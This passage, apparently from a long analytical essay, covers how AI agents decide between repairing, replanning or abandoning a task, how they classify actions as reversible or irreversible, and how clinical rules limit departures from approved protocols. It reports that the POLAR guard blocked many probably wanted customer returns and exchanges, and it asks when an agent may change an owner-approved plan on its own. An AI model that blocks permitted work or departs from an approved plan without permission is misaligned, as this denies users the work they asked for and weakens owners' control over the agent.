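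At depth zero a repair costs nothing. As the damage deepens, the payoff of repair falls while the other two stay the same. Repair therefore beats replanning up to a threshold depth d*, where

c_R(d*) + Δ(d*) = c_P + σn[δ_P − δ_R(d*)].

Beyond that depth, the agent should replan if replanning is worth at least as much as abandoning. If abandoning is worth more, the agent never replans. It repairs while repair is worth more than W and abandons otherwise.

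As a baseline, Tewari uses a plan with n = 30, V = 40 and c_P = 3. The cost of repair is 6d^1.2 and the loss of quality is 8d^1.5. A new plan has a distance of 0.8 per action (24 in all), and a repair has a distance of 0.25d per action. The payoffs at three depths are then:

| Depth | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
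| 0.5 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.8 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

When changing the plan carries no penalty, the threshold depth is about 0.32, the solution to 6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 = 3. With a stability penalty of 0.25 per unit of distance, a new plan at a distance of 24 incurs another 6 points, and the threshold rises to about 0.65. A plan with half its actions damaged is therefore worth replacing in the first case but repairing in the second.

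The penalty also affects when to abandon the task. If abandoning is worth 30, replanning is barely better than abandoning at a penalty of 0.25 and becomes worse once the penalty passes about 0.29. The agent should then repair shallow damage and abandon the task after deep damage. If abandoning is worth less, a penalty above about 0.67 makes repair better than replanning at every depth, which Tewari calls stability lock-in.

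These numbers are illustrative, since Tewari chose the curves and fitted no parameter to data. The paper compares only the direction of the model's results with those of the plan-stability experiments by Fox and colleagues and the travel study by Yuan and colleagues. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible holdings that the paper's themes could affect. Anyone can still check the proofs that the threshold follows from the assumptions. A separate program also tested the propositions in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model and found no violations. This is evidence that the algebra is right, but not that real repairs behave like the curves.

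### How damage spreads through a plan

One broken action can affect many others, depending on how the plan fits together. If every action is equally likely to break, the average number of actions that the agent must re-check after one breaks is

1 + R(G)/n,

where R(G) counts the pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through others. In a chain of eight steps, every pair counts. There are 28 pairs, so the average is 1 + 28/8 = 4.5. Two separate chains of four have six pairs each, which gives 1 + 12/8 = 2.5. The shop's plan falls between them. If closing the account depends on deleting the database, the plan has 21 such pairs and an average of about 3.6.

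If the threshold of 0.32 applied to an eight-step plan, the agent would replan whenever it had to re-check three or more steps. In the single chain, a break in any of the first six steps would trigger replanning. In the two chains, only a break in the first two steps of either chain would, which is four steps out of eight. Splitting a task into independent parts therefore makes more breakdowns small enough to repair.

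But the measure can badly overstate the damage. After step five, the shop has three actions left. The late orders invalidate the email and the deletion, and closing the account depends on the deletion, so all three are affected and the effective depth is 3/3 = 1. At that depth, repair's only advantage over replanning in the model is that it changes the plan less. But the agent can keep all three actions by adding four steps that rescue the orders. Tewari acknowledges that counting every dependent action as damaged is a worst case, because a substitute for the broken part may restore the rest. An agent should check the affected actions before it decides how many to replace.

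### Living with a mismatch, and repairing too often

An agent can keep a plan that is no longer the best one if switching would lose more than it gains. Suppose the new database provider slows its copying service, and another tool would now copy the data faster. If switching takes an hour and saves ten minutes of copying, the agent should carry on. In Tewari's model for repeated disruptions, a mismatch between plan and world causes a loss in every period, and revising the plan causes a separate loss. As long as that second loss is never zero and the task is worth continuing, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch.

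In a version with two periods, the agent should carry on if the mismatch costs no more than κ/(2 − p) per period, where κ is the cost of a revision and p is the chance of a new disruption in the second period. With a revision cost of 3, it should tolerate a cost per period of up to 1.5 if no disruption is coming, 2 if the chance is one half, and 3 if a disruption is certain. The threshold rises because revising now is worth less when the revised plan is less likely to last. In the version without a time limit, more frequent disruptions made the agent more tolerant in 22 of 25 randomly chosen cases, though Tewari has no proof that this holds generally.

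This looks like the opposite of the Tileworld result, where fast change favoured the cautious agent, but change has different effects in the two settings. In Tileworld the target can vanish, which makes the rest of the plan useless, and a bold agent doesn't find out until it reconsiders. In Tewari's model the agent always knows the size of the mismatch, and the plan still works, though less well. The shop's late orders don't fit Tewari's model, because they cause little trouble from day to day but then make step seven destructive. An agent should tolerate a mismatch only if its remaining actions still pass their commit checks.

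Repairs also accumulate. Tewari calls the number of repairs since the last fresh plan "patch debt" and assumes that each one adds a lasting burden. In the shop, the first repair might add a script that forwards marketplace orders, the second an exception for refunds, and the third a correction for refunds that the script forwards twice. Every later change has to work around all of them. As the debt grows, the agent should become less willing to repair and should eventually rebuild the plan. But if the burden of the debt levels off below the extra burden of rebuilding, it can be best to keep patching indefinitely. The case for rebuilding as debt grows also depends on repairs making the plan messier, and some repairs simplify it.

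### When measuring the damage is worthwhile

To use the threshold rule, the agent must know how deep the damage is, and finding out takes work. Measuring is useful only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose there is no penalty for changing the plan and the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. By the table's payoffs, an agent that doesn't measure should replan, for 37 points. An agent that measures will repair at 0.2 and replan at 0.5, for an average of about 37.7. Measuring is worth up to 0.7 points, nearly a quarter of the points lost by making a new plan. If the depth is either 0.5 or 0.8, the agent should replan in both cases, so measuring gains nothing.

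A stability penalty of 0.25 reverses this. Repair is then best at both 0.2 and 0.5, so telling them apart has no value, while telling 0.5 from 0.8 gains about 1.3 points. Tewari concludes that always replanning without a diagnosis is the best policy when the damage is predictably deep and a new plan is better than giving up.

That conclusion holds only if an agent can make a good new plan without knowing what went wrong. But the agents Singh and colleagues tested completed tasks less often when they revised their strategy without a diagnosis. If the shop's agent replans without learning about the marketplace program, it will probably plan again to copy the database once and then delete it. So a diagnosis can be worthwhile even when the agent is certain to replan.

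### If replanning were free

Language models are making it cheaper to produce a plan. Tewari argues that if the cost fell to zero, an agent would have only one reason to keep its old plan, namely that others rely on it. The argument has four premises:

1. A fresh plan is the best plan available from the present state, so a repaired plan is never better.
2. The only advantages of repair are that it may cost less than replanning and that it disturbs fewer of the arrangements others have made.
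3. Replanning costs nothing.
4. A fresh plan is worth more than abandoning the task.

It follows that an agent should replan at every disturbance if nobody relies on its plan. In the model, the threshold depth falls to zero when c_P and σ are both zero. With free replanning and a stability price σ of 0.25, the threshold is still about 0.48, so reliance alone can justify a good deal of repair. (Tewari allows one exception, for small damage that the agent can patch for free without making the plan worse.) William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati made a similar argument informally in 2005. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who objects must dispute a premise.

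The first premise assumes that the planner succeeds, but a new plan isn't reliably the best one available. Paglieri and colleagues' agents did worse when they planned constantly, even though planning took no time. A new plan can still improve on the old one when the agent has learned something since, which the model leaves out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) finds that plans written after exploring a website matched human plans less closely than the first drafts did (56.1% of the plans in ordinary language were perfect matches, down from 60.6%), yet agents completed significantly more of their subgoals.

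Even in Tewari's model, a small risk of error is enough to justify keeping a plan that nobody else relies on. An extension in Tewari's appendix gives replanning a chance of failure, after which the agent abandons the task. Suppose one new plan in ten fails, abandoning is worth 20, and replanning is free. With the same curves as before and no one relying on the plan, an agent whose repairs always work should still repair damage up to a depth of about 0.24. If one repair in ten also fails, the threshold drops only to about 0.23, because the agent can replan after a failed repair.

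The second premise leaves out what an agent has learned by testing the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues note that when a planner's model of the world is incomplete, a new plan may need further simulation before anyone can trust it. This would be true even of an agent working alone. Suppose the shop's agent has rehearsed its plan on a spare copy of the database and found that the steps work in the planned order. A new plan might look better but fail in a way that the rehearsal had ruled out for the old one.

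Tewari could count human approval of the old plan as part of the stability penalty, since that penalty includes the burden of oversight. But the model applies the same penalty to every changed action, so the shop's agent would be penalized no more for dropping the backup than for dropping the email to customers. The penalty would protect a safeguard only if it depended on which action changes.

Two other possible advantages are weaker. Talamadupula and colleagues mention set-up costs that an agent has already paid, but these are part of the present state. If the shop has paid for a year with the new provider, a planner starting from today can take that into account. Bratman stresses that people also need to coordinate with themselves over time. Someone writing a book can justify first-year sacrifices only if they expect not to drop the project at the first excuse. A software agent likewise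 leaves behind notes and half-finished scripts that assume the old plan. Tewari's penalty could cover these too, but the conclusion would then apply to everything that depends on the plan, not only to other people.

The third premise is true only of writing a plan. Tewari suggests reading the cost of replanning, c_P, from logs of tokens and delays, and those costs may well approach zero. But rehearsing a new migration on a copy of the database might still take a day. Replanning isn't free if c_P includes that day, and if c_P leaves it out, the model treats an untested plan as if it were as trustworthy as a tested one.

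The value of abandoning a task depends on how much of it is half done, but the fourth premise treats that value as fixed. Before step three, the shop's agent could abandon the move and leave nothing worse than an empty database and an unused backup. After step five, abandoning it would leave customers' orders split between two systems. If that lowers the value of abandoning from 30 to 20, the stability price at which abandoning becomes better than replanning rises from about 0.29 to about 0.71. An agent that set the value once, at the start, would give up too readily in the middle. The value would rise again once the late orders were safely in the new database, so the agent would have to re-estimate it at each step from what it has already changed and what it could still fix.

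## What can be undone, compensated or neither

An agent that revises its plan can drop any action it has not yet taken, but it may not be able to undo those it has. An action is reversible if the agent can undo its effect exactly. It is compensable if the agent can't undo the effect but can make it acceptable with extra effort or expense, as when a shop sends a correction after an incorrect email. It is irreversible if the agent can do neither.

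### Classifying the eight steps

| Step | How to take it back | Class at first | What changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | Delete the file | Reversible | Little, since the file is only a copy |
| 2. Create the new database | Delete it | Reversible | Compensable once it holds new orders, which the agent must move first |
| 3. Copy the records | Remove the copies | Reversible | Compensable once staff have edited them |
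| 4. Check the counts | Nothing to take back | Read-only | Nothing |
| 5. Point the shop at the new database | Point it back | Reversible | Compensable after the first new order, which the agent must copy back |
| 6. Email customers | Send a correction | Compensable | Nothing makes it reversible, since customers can't unread it |
| 7. Delete the old database | Restore the backup | Reversible if the backup is complete | Irreversible once some orders exist nowhere else |
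| 8. Close the old account | Open another | Compensable | Irreversible if the account held the only copy of something |

Whether an action can be undone or compensated depends on the state of the world as well as on the command. If the agent had deleted the old database while the backup was current, it could have restored every order. Now that the marketplace program has added late orders, the same command would destroy the only copy of them. A fresh backup would make the deletion reversible again, but only until the next order arrives.

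A later step can also change whether an earlier one can be undone or compensated. If the backup file is stored with the old provider, closing the account in step eight will delete the file, and the agent will no longer be able to undo step seven.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it, and that records some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds. When an airline agent cancels a booking and then rebooks the same flight, the new booking has a different reservation number, so the paper treats the cancellation as compensable rather than fully reversible. Restoring a database could fall short in a similar way if the restored database had an address that the warehouse's programs didn't know.

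### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, a database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each short transaction releases its records when it finishes, and each comes with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

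- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, if the saga has to stop after step j

A compensating transaction undoes a step's own effect without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 reserved seats, a saga reserves one more, and three other customers then book. To compensate, the system must subtract one from the current total of 44. Writing back the old value of 40 would also remove the other three customers' bookings from the count.

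The compensating steps run in reverse because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If the shop's agent had to back out after step five, it would first point the shop back at the old database and copy the new orders there, then delete the new database. If it deleted the new database first, customers would still be using it.

If the programmer sets save-points in a saga, the system can respond to a failure by compensating only for the steps since the last save-point and trying again from there. It can also recover forwards, by carrying out the missing steps. After step five, the shop would probably do better to go forwards, since copying the late orders is less disruptive than moving customers back.

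Garcia-Molina and Salem also considered a crash that destroys the program containing the compensation steps. They proposed that the first transaction store all the later ones, including the compensating ones, in the database. A language-model agent needs a similar precaution because it may crash or lose track of its earlier work. Before the agent redirects the shop, it should record the old address and how to switch back to it, and keep that record where another agent or a person can find it.

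### Rolling back to the first conflict

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these ideas to an agent whose user changes the request partway through a task. It uses the same three classes and adds a fourth for actions that only read information. Its main conclusion is that the actions an agent has already taken limit how well it can adapt. Better planning can't remove this limit, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

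They define the cost of adapting as

AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste,

where C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions and C_waste is the cost of the completed steps that the agent discards. To keep the total low, the agent follows a rule called earliest-conflict rollback:

1. Go through the completed actions in order and find the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. Call it action i.
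2. Return to the point just before it, k* = i − 1, and keep everything up to there.
3. Undo or compensate action i and everything after it, as far as possible.
4. Make a new plan from the resulting state.

Going back less far would leave the conflict in place, while going back further would discard more work without reducing the compensation. The rule therefore minimizes both discarded work and compensation, provided that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new request and that neither quantity decreases as the agent goes further back.

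In one test scenario, an agent planning an event searches for venues, drafts a budget and sends a proposal for an indoor dinner. The user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. Under the rule, the agent keeps its eight research and drafting steps, corrects the proposal and replans the rest.

The experiment used three simulated scenarios of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The main set had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven methods. A second instance of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the five main methods.

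| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Roll back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on under the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rolling back to the first conflict gave about the same quality as a full restart and discarded far fewer steps, but it used about 17% more tokens. It discarded so few steps largely because each change in the test contradicted the first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, so the agent usually had only one step to take back. When the researchers used a scripted stand-in for the model and delayed the change until all such actions were complete, rolling back wasted about 2.1 steps and restarting wasted 7.7.

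The benefit to quality is less certain. Rolling back scored much higher than carrying on when the user added a restriction, such as a budget limit (2.72 against 1.92), but no higher when the user only asked for something extra (3.60 against 3.63). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a full restart scored 2.48 and rolling back scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user (2.08). Some agents may do better starting afresh than continuing from a partly undone history.

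Zhai and colleagues treat changes in the world as a separate problem. Their classes still apply to it, because an email is equally hard to take back whether the user's request or the world has changed. Keeping sound work should still save effort too. But unlike a changed request, a change in the world may make the agent's earlier observations out of date, and the agent has to discover the conflict itself. After a rollback to just before step five, the shop's agent would still remember that the counts matched in step four, but it would need to count again before relying on that.

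### Problems with the theory

Zhai and colleagues misleadingly call their read-only class "idempotent". An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file qualifies, but so does deleting a database, since a second deletion has no further effect. Software documentation often marks commands as idempotent to show that they are safe to retry. An agent that took the label to mean "changes nothing" would put the most destructive step in the shop's plan into the safest class.

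Another problem concerns the measure of how hard a task is to revise. The reversibility ratio is

ρ = (number of read-only and reversible tools) / (number of tools available).

Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that can't be fully undone. This doesn't follow, because an agent doesn't use all its tools equally often. Suppose an agent can read a file, create a draft, delete a draft and send an email. The ratio is 0.75, so a run of 20 steps should contain, on average, at least five such actions. But the count would be one if the agent read 19 files and sent one email, and 20 if it only sent emails. An action that can't be undone also matters only if it conflicts with the change. A better measure would count the planned actions that the agent could not undo at the time it expects to take them.

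The rollback rule also checks only compensable and irreversible actions for conflicts. The shop's backup is reversible, because the agent can delete the file, and the count is read-only, so the rule would check neither, even though the late orders have made both out of date. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the language model's compatibility check handles such cases, but their algorithm never runs that check on reversible or read-only actions. If the agent keeps "backup complete" in its history, it may then delete the old database. The agent should recheck every earlier result that the remaining steps rely on, even if the action that produced it is easy to undo.

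The rule can also undo too much. It reverses everything after the first conflict, including actions unrelated to the change. If an agent sends a wrong proposal and then books a hotel that still suits the user, following the rule means it cancels the hotel and pays the fee. The proof covers only the choice of which point to return to, so it leaves out the option of correcting the proposal and keeping the hotel. The dependencies in the plan would show which later actions rely on the wrong one.

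The published algorithm also takes actions back in the order the agent carried them out, whereas a saga starts with the most recent one. This hardly mattered in the main experiment, because there was usually only one action to take back. In the shop, the algorithm could delete the new database while customers were still using it.

The most serious difficulty is that an inverse may stop working, or may destroy what other people have done since. Deleting a file exactly reverses creating it only until somebody else writes to the file, although Zhai and colleagues list the two as an exact pair. Similarly, restoring an earlier copy of a whole system removes everyone's later changes along with the agent's.

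In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach with TaskVM, a program that lets users supervise an agent working across several applications. If a colleague edits a shared document during the task, TaskVM shows the edit as a conflict for the user to settle instead of overwriting it. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can and can't restore. In tests with GPT-5.6-sol, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two simpler agents succeeded in none of three and none of five trials, but they had no restore function, so TaskVM's two failures are more informative than the comparison.

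### What recovery systems achieve

Developers can build recovery into the software around an agent instead of relying on the model to work it out. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then tries an alternative. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed actions, most recent first, and tells the agent what it has done.

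The researchers tested RAC on simulated customer-service tasks, where an agent succeeded if it either completed the task or handed it to a person without leaving unwanted effects behind. With RAC, success rose from 82% to 97% on airline tasks, from 90% to 100% on retail tasks and from 45% to 99% on telecom tasks. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensation in advance, did about as well, with 97%, 98% and 100%. RAC used fewer tokens than SagaLLM on airline and retail tasks but more on telecom tasks.

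In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even when given instructions and examples for recovery. RAC succeeded in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three with GPT-5.4. These are very few runs, but they suggest that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a successful rollback.

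If RAC finds no way to reverse a tool's effect, it treats the tool as having no effect to reverse. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error would interrupt harmless actions that have no inverse, such as printing a message. The default is dangerous because deleting a database often has no inverse either, so RAC could skip the action that most needs attention. If a compensating action fails, the published procedure stops the rollback and reports the error, which leaves the task only partly reversed.

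RAC acts when a tool reports an error or when a check written by the developer finds a problem. The shop's late orders produce no tool error, so RAC would do nothing about them unless the developer had written a check for them.

POLAR works before the action instead. For each tool, a person records what could reverse it and how much would be lost. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would take it back and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest action:

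φ(π) = min φ(u), over all actions u in the sequence π.

In the main tests, POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tried it with six models on the same three kinds of customer-service task, and the average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return and 103 of its attempts to process an exchange, many of which may have been what the customer wanted.

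The gains may not come from POLAR's reasoning about inverses. One model gained 0.087 points with a restricted version of POLAR that blocked nearly every airline change, compared with 0.080 with the full system. The two results came from separate runs with overlapping margins of error, so they are not evidence that the full system beat simple refusal. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the scores don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

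Whether an agent can undo an action doesn't settle whether it should take it. The shop can't recall its email to customers. POLAR treats outgoing messages as irreversible, so it would block the email even after every order had arrived safely. An agent needs a way to take irreversible actions that its owner wants, after checking that the conditions for those actions hold.

A third system, *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), uses a team of agents to repair faults in cloud services. It allows only actions that have an undo operation. It replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and blocks the rest.

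The agents carry out repairs in batches of up to 20 commands. Before and after each batch, STRATUS measures the severity of the fault,

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. It keeps the batch if severity has not risen overall and otherwise undoes it. In one of the paper's examples, severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9, so the repair stays. In another, it goes from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state. This lets the agents try a repair that makes things briefly worse. On two sets of simulated faults, STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.

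Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level between batches. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS can make its own agents take turns, but it can't stop a colleague's marketplace program from making changes at the same time. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect undo is hard when an application has its own data or has already contacted other systems. The guarantee also covers only what the severity measure counts. Losing the late orders might not trigger an alert or reduce capacity, so a batch that destroyed them could pass.

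Few other systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and finds a rollback mechanism in 27, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving information. Some of the 27 only revert the agent's own records, and the survey describes undoing effects in the outside world as rarer still. Many of the 435 works concern memory and would not need rollback, so the figure doesn't measure how common rollback is among agents that act. It is more telling that none of the action tests discussed in the survey checks whether the agent recorded how to reverse what it did.

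*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published studies, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The review includes only one study of agent applications in production.

### Putting irreversible steps last

Because recovery is unreliable, it is better to plan so that the agent seldom needs it. Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring irreversible steps. In a saga, for example, the last step needs no compensating step, because nothing after it can fail and force the system to go back. An irreversible action can therefore go last without weakening the guarantee, but if it goes earlier, a later failure could leave the agent unable to go back.

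If a plan has more than one irreversible step, the agent can't go back once it has taken the first, so every later step should be one it can safely retry until it succeeds. Closing the shop's old account is such a step. If the provider rejects the request, the agent can try again the next day, and the shop loses only a little in fees.

Waiting also gives the agent more chances to learn that the irreversible step would be a mistake. Suppose it could carry out m other steps either before or after the deletion. Each has an independent chance q of revealing a reason not to delete, deleting wrongly would cost L, and waiting costs c per step. The agent should do the other steps first if

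L × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] > m × c.

A small running cost can be worth paying to delay a large, permanent loss. For illustration, with five steps, a 5% chance at each step that evidence against acting appears, a loss of $10,000 and a waiting cost of $50 per step, waiting saves about $2,260 on average and costs $250. If the agent notices the evidence only a third of the time, the saving falls to about $810, which is still more than the cost.

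The agent must recheck the conditions just before the irreversible step, with a commit check where the system allows one. Putting the step last leaves more time for the facts it depends on to change after the agent first observes them, so delay without a recheck can increase the risk of acting on outdated facts.

Delay has other drawbacks. While it waits, the shop pays for two databases and keeps customers' personal data in two places, which gives an intruder two chances to steal it. In other tasks, the agent can lose what it wants by waiting. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket only after settling everything else may find that the flight is full. Paying extra for a refundable ticket would make the purchase reversible. Sometimes the agent can't delay at all, as when a venue won't confirm a booking until it has a deposit. The agent should then check as much as it can before it pays.

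In the shop, the agent should rescue the late orders, make a fresh backup outside the old account and email customers. It should then keep the old database for a month before deleting it and closing the account. The month gives other people time to find problems that no check covers. For example, a customer may complain that their gift card balance has vanished while the old database still holds the correct amount.

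## When a clinician may depart from an agreed protocol

Keeping the old database for a month may be wise, but the owner approved a plan without that delay. An agent needs to know which such changes it can make on its own and which need permission. Medicine has detailed rules about this.

### Trial plans and treatment guidelines

A protocol deviation is any departure from an approved clinical procedure or trial plan, with or without good reason.

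A clinical trial's protocol specifies who can take part, which treatment they receive and what the staff must measure. The sponsor, often a drug company, is responsible for the whole trial. An ethics committee reviews the protocol to protect the participants, and the clinician in charge at each site, called the investigator, agrees to follow it. Departing from the protocol can harm a participant or make the results unreliable.

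Outside trials, a protocol is usually a treatment guideline, which describes how to treat a typical patient with a condition. A clinician who thinks the guideline doesn't suit a particular patient can depart from it without asking a committee, but may have to defend the decision later, perhaps in court. *Claims allege failure to follow guidelines*, an article on malpractice claims, advises physicians to write down why the guideline did not apply and to explain this to the patient or family.

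The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a protocol deviation neutrally, as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the protocol. The definition comes from *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), guidance that was still a draft in August 2026. Most deviations are accidents that somebody discovers afterwards, such as a forgotten test. The FDA calls a deviation important if it might significantly affect the study data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Giving the wrong dose is important, but seeing a participant slightly outside the scheduled dates generally isn't.

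"Violation" has no settled meaning, though it sounds worse than "deviation". *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 876 deviations, mainly operational ones such as a visit involving more than one clinical officer, and 45 violations. All the violations came from a configuration error that gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI tool under test. Nobody had broken a rule on purpose, so "violation" here referred to the threat to the comparison.

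A departure from protocol is an error if it makes things worse through a mistake, and a justified adaptation if a competent clinician would choose it because, on what they know at the time, following the protocol would serve the patient less well. The outcome alone can't distinguish the two. In HealthExec's *The human aspects of decision support*, the researcher Vimla Patel describes a resident (a doctor in specialist training) whose patient was lucid and had a wounded leg and a high temperature. The resident skipped a head x-ray that the guideline required and ordered blood cultures instead. The cultures showed an acute infection, and antibiotics resolved the problem. The patient's condition was a good reason to look for infection, but finding one doesn't show that skipping the x-ray was safe, since the resident could have ordered both tests.

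### What the trial rules permit

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the current European text of an international standard for clinical trials. It tells investigators to follow the protocol and to deviate only where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard to participants. Any other change must wait for the ethics committee to approve an amendment, unless the change is purely logistical or administrative and local regulations allow it to go ahead.

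American law has separate rules for drugs and medical devices. In drug trials, section 312.66 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids an investigator to change the research without the committee's approval, "except where necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to human subjects". The FDA restates this rule in its draft. For devices, *§ 812.150 Reports*, in the government's online edition of the Code (eCFR), makes an exception for a deviation that protects a participant's life or physical well-being in an emergency.

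| Where the rule applies | When the investigator can act first | Who must hear about it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | To eliminate an immediate hazard to participants | The sponsor and the ethics committee, promptly, and regulators where applicable |
| US drug trials | To eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants | The ethics committee, promptly, and the FDA through a later protocol amendment |
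| US device trials | To protect a participant's life or physical well-being in an emergency | The sponsor and the ethics committee, as soon as possible and within 5 working days of the emergency |

Under section 812.35 of the eCFR, device sponsors must tell the FDA about the deviation within five working days of learning of it. If the investigator and the sponsor both take all the time they are allowed, the FDA will hear of the emergency ten working days after it happened.

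The main drug rule doesn't give a deadline in days. But when the emergency leads to a change in the protocol, the FDA's draft also refers to section 56.104(c) for notifying the committee. As quoted by Michigan State University, that section requires a report within five working days. It is an awkward fit for a protocol change because it covers the emergency use of an experimental product on a patient who has no standard treatment available.

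An investigator may also want to make an exception that isn't urgent, such as enrolling one person who is above the age limit. In a drug trial, the ethics committee must approve this in advance, and the sponsor should too. In a device trial, the sponsor must approve it, and the FDA and the committee must also approve it if the exception may affect the scientific soundness of the plan or the participants' rights, safety or welfare. The FDA thinks intentional departures for a single participant should be extremely rare, because a good protocol has enough flexibility built in, such as a range of dates for each visit.

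### How the exception stays narrow

The exception depends on urgency, a protective purpose, a departure no larger than necessary, and a prompt report.

None of these rules defines "immediate" in hours. The word most naturally means that the harm would happen before an approval could arrive. If a participant starts struggling to breathe during an infusion, the investigator should stop it at once, but if a rash is likely to get worse over several months, there is time to propose an amendment. The word "apparent" in the American drug rule seems to cover an investigator who stops an infusion because of an alarming reading that is later traced to a faulty monitor.

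An investigator may depart from the protocol without asking first only to remove a hazard to participants. A higher dose that might work better is a possible improvement rather than a hazard, so the investigator must ask before changing it. The same applies to changes that would save money or produce cleaner data. Without this limit, investigators could each run a slightly different trial, none of which the committee had reviewed.

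The word "necessary" governs how far the investigator may deviate as well as whether to deviate at all, which implies that a departure must be minimal, though the rules don't use that word. If pausing the infusion removes the hazard, giving a different experimental drug is not necessary. The device rule omits "necessary", so its text supports this limit less clearly. The smallest safe departure may involve more than stopping a treatment, because stopping can itself cause harm. When a trial ends early, the European Medicines Agency expects investigators to make sure that participants get appropriate therapy and follow-up.

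The report to the ethics committee should describe the hazard, what the investigator changed, and any amendment that should follow. The FDA counts an emergency change as a deviation if it happens before the committee approves it, so the change stays on the record even when the investigator acted properly. The report also protects participants at other hospitals, who may face the same hazard. Under the international standard, the sponsor has to find the cause and consider changing the protocol for everyone.

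A trial can also grant wider discretion in advance. AIRWAYS-2 compared ways of managing the airway of patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. According to *Research paramedics’ observations regarding the challenges and strategies employed*, the trial's training stressed that paramedics were free to deviate if they thought it was in the patient's best interests. Deviations occurred in 870 cases (9.4%), but that figure includes patients whom the wrong paramedic enrolled or treated, so it doesn't measure how often paramedics used their discretion. Some departures had more to do with rank than with the patient. Paramedics often reported that nobody challenged a clinician from outside the trial who was already managing the airway or wanted to take over.

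### Deviations that nobody notices or reports

Staff can report a deviation only once they know about it. *Data quality in an HIV vaccine efficacy clinical trial in South Africa* describes 4,074 reported deviations among 5,407 enrolments. Half of them took 31 days or more to come to the site's attention, and a quarter took at least 146 days. A reporting deadline that starts when the site becomes aware of a deviation does not shorten this delay. Most of the deviations (69%) were omissions of data or procedures, and staff attributed over half of the omissions to the national lockdown at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had made the protocol impossible to follow in many places at once.

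People may also know about deviations and not report them. Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues (2016), in *An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee*, reviewed the deviations reported to one Mumbai hospital's committee over more than three and a half years. Only 73 of 1,387 studies had reported any. Of the 447 deviations reported, 402 came from drug-company studies, and hardly any came from dissertations or studies started by the hospital's own investigators. Company studies may be more complicated and so have more to report. But it is hard to believe that about 95% of the studies went exactly to plan, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that people followed the protocol.

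### Errors and innovations in a trauma unit

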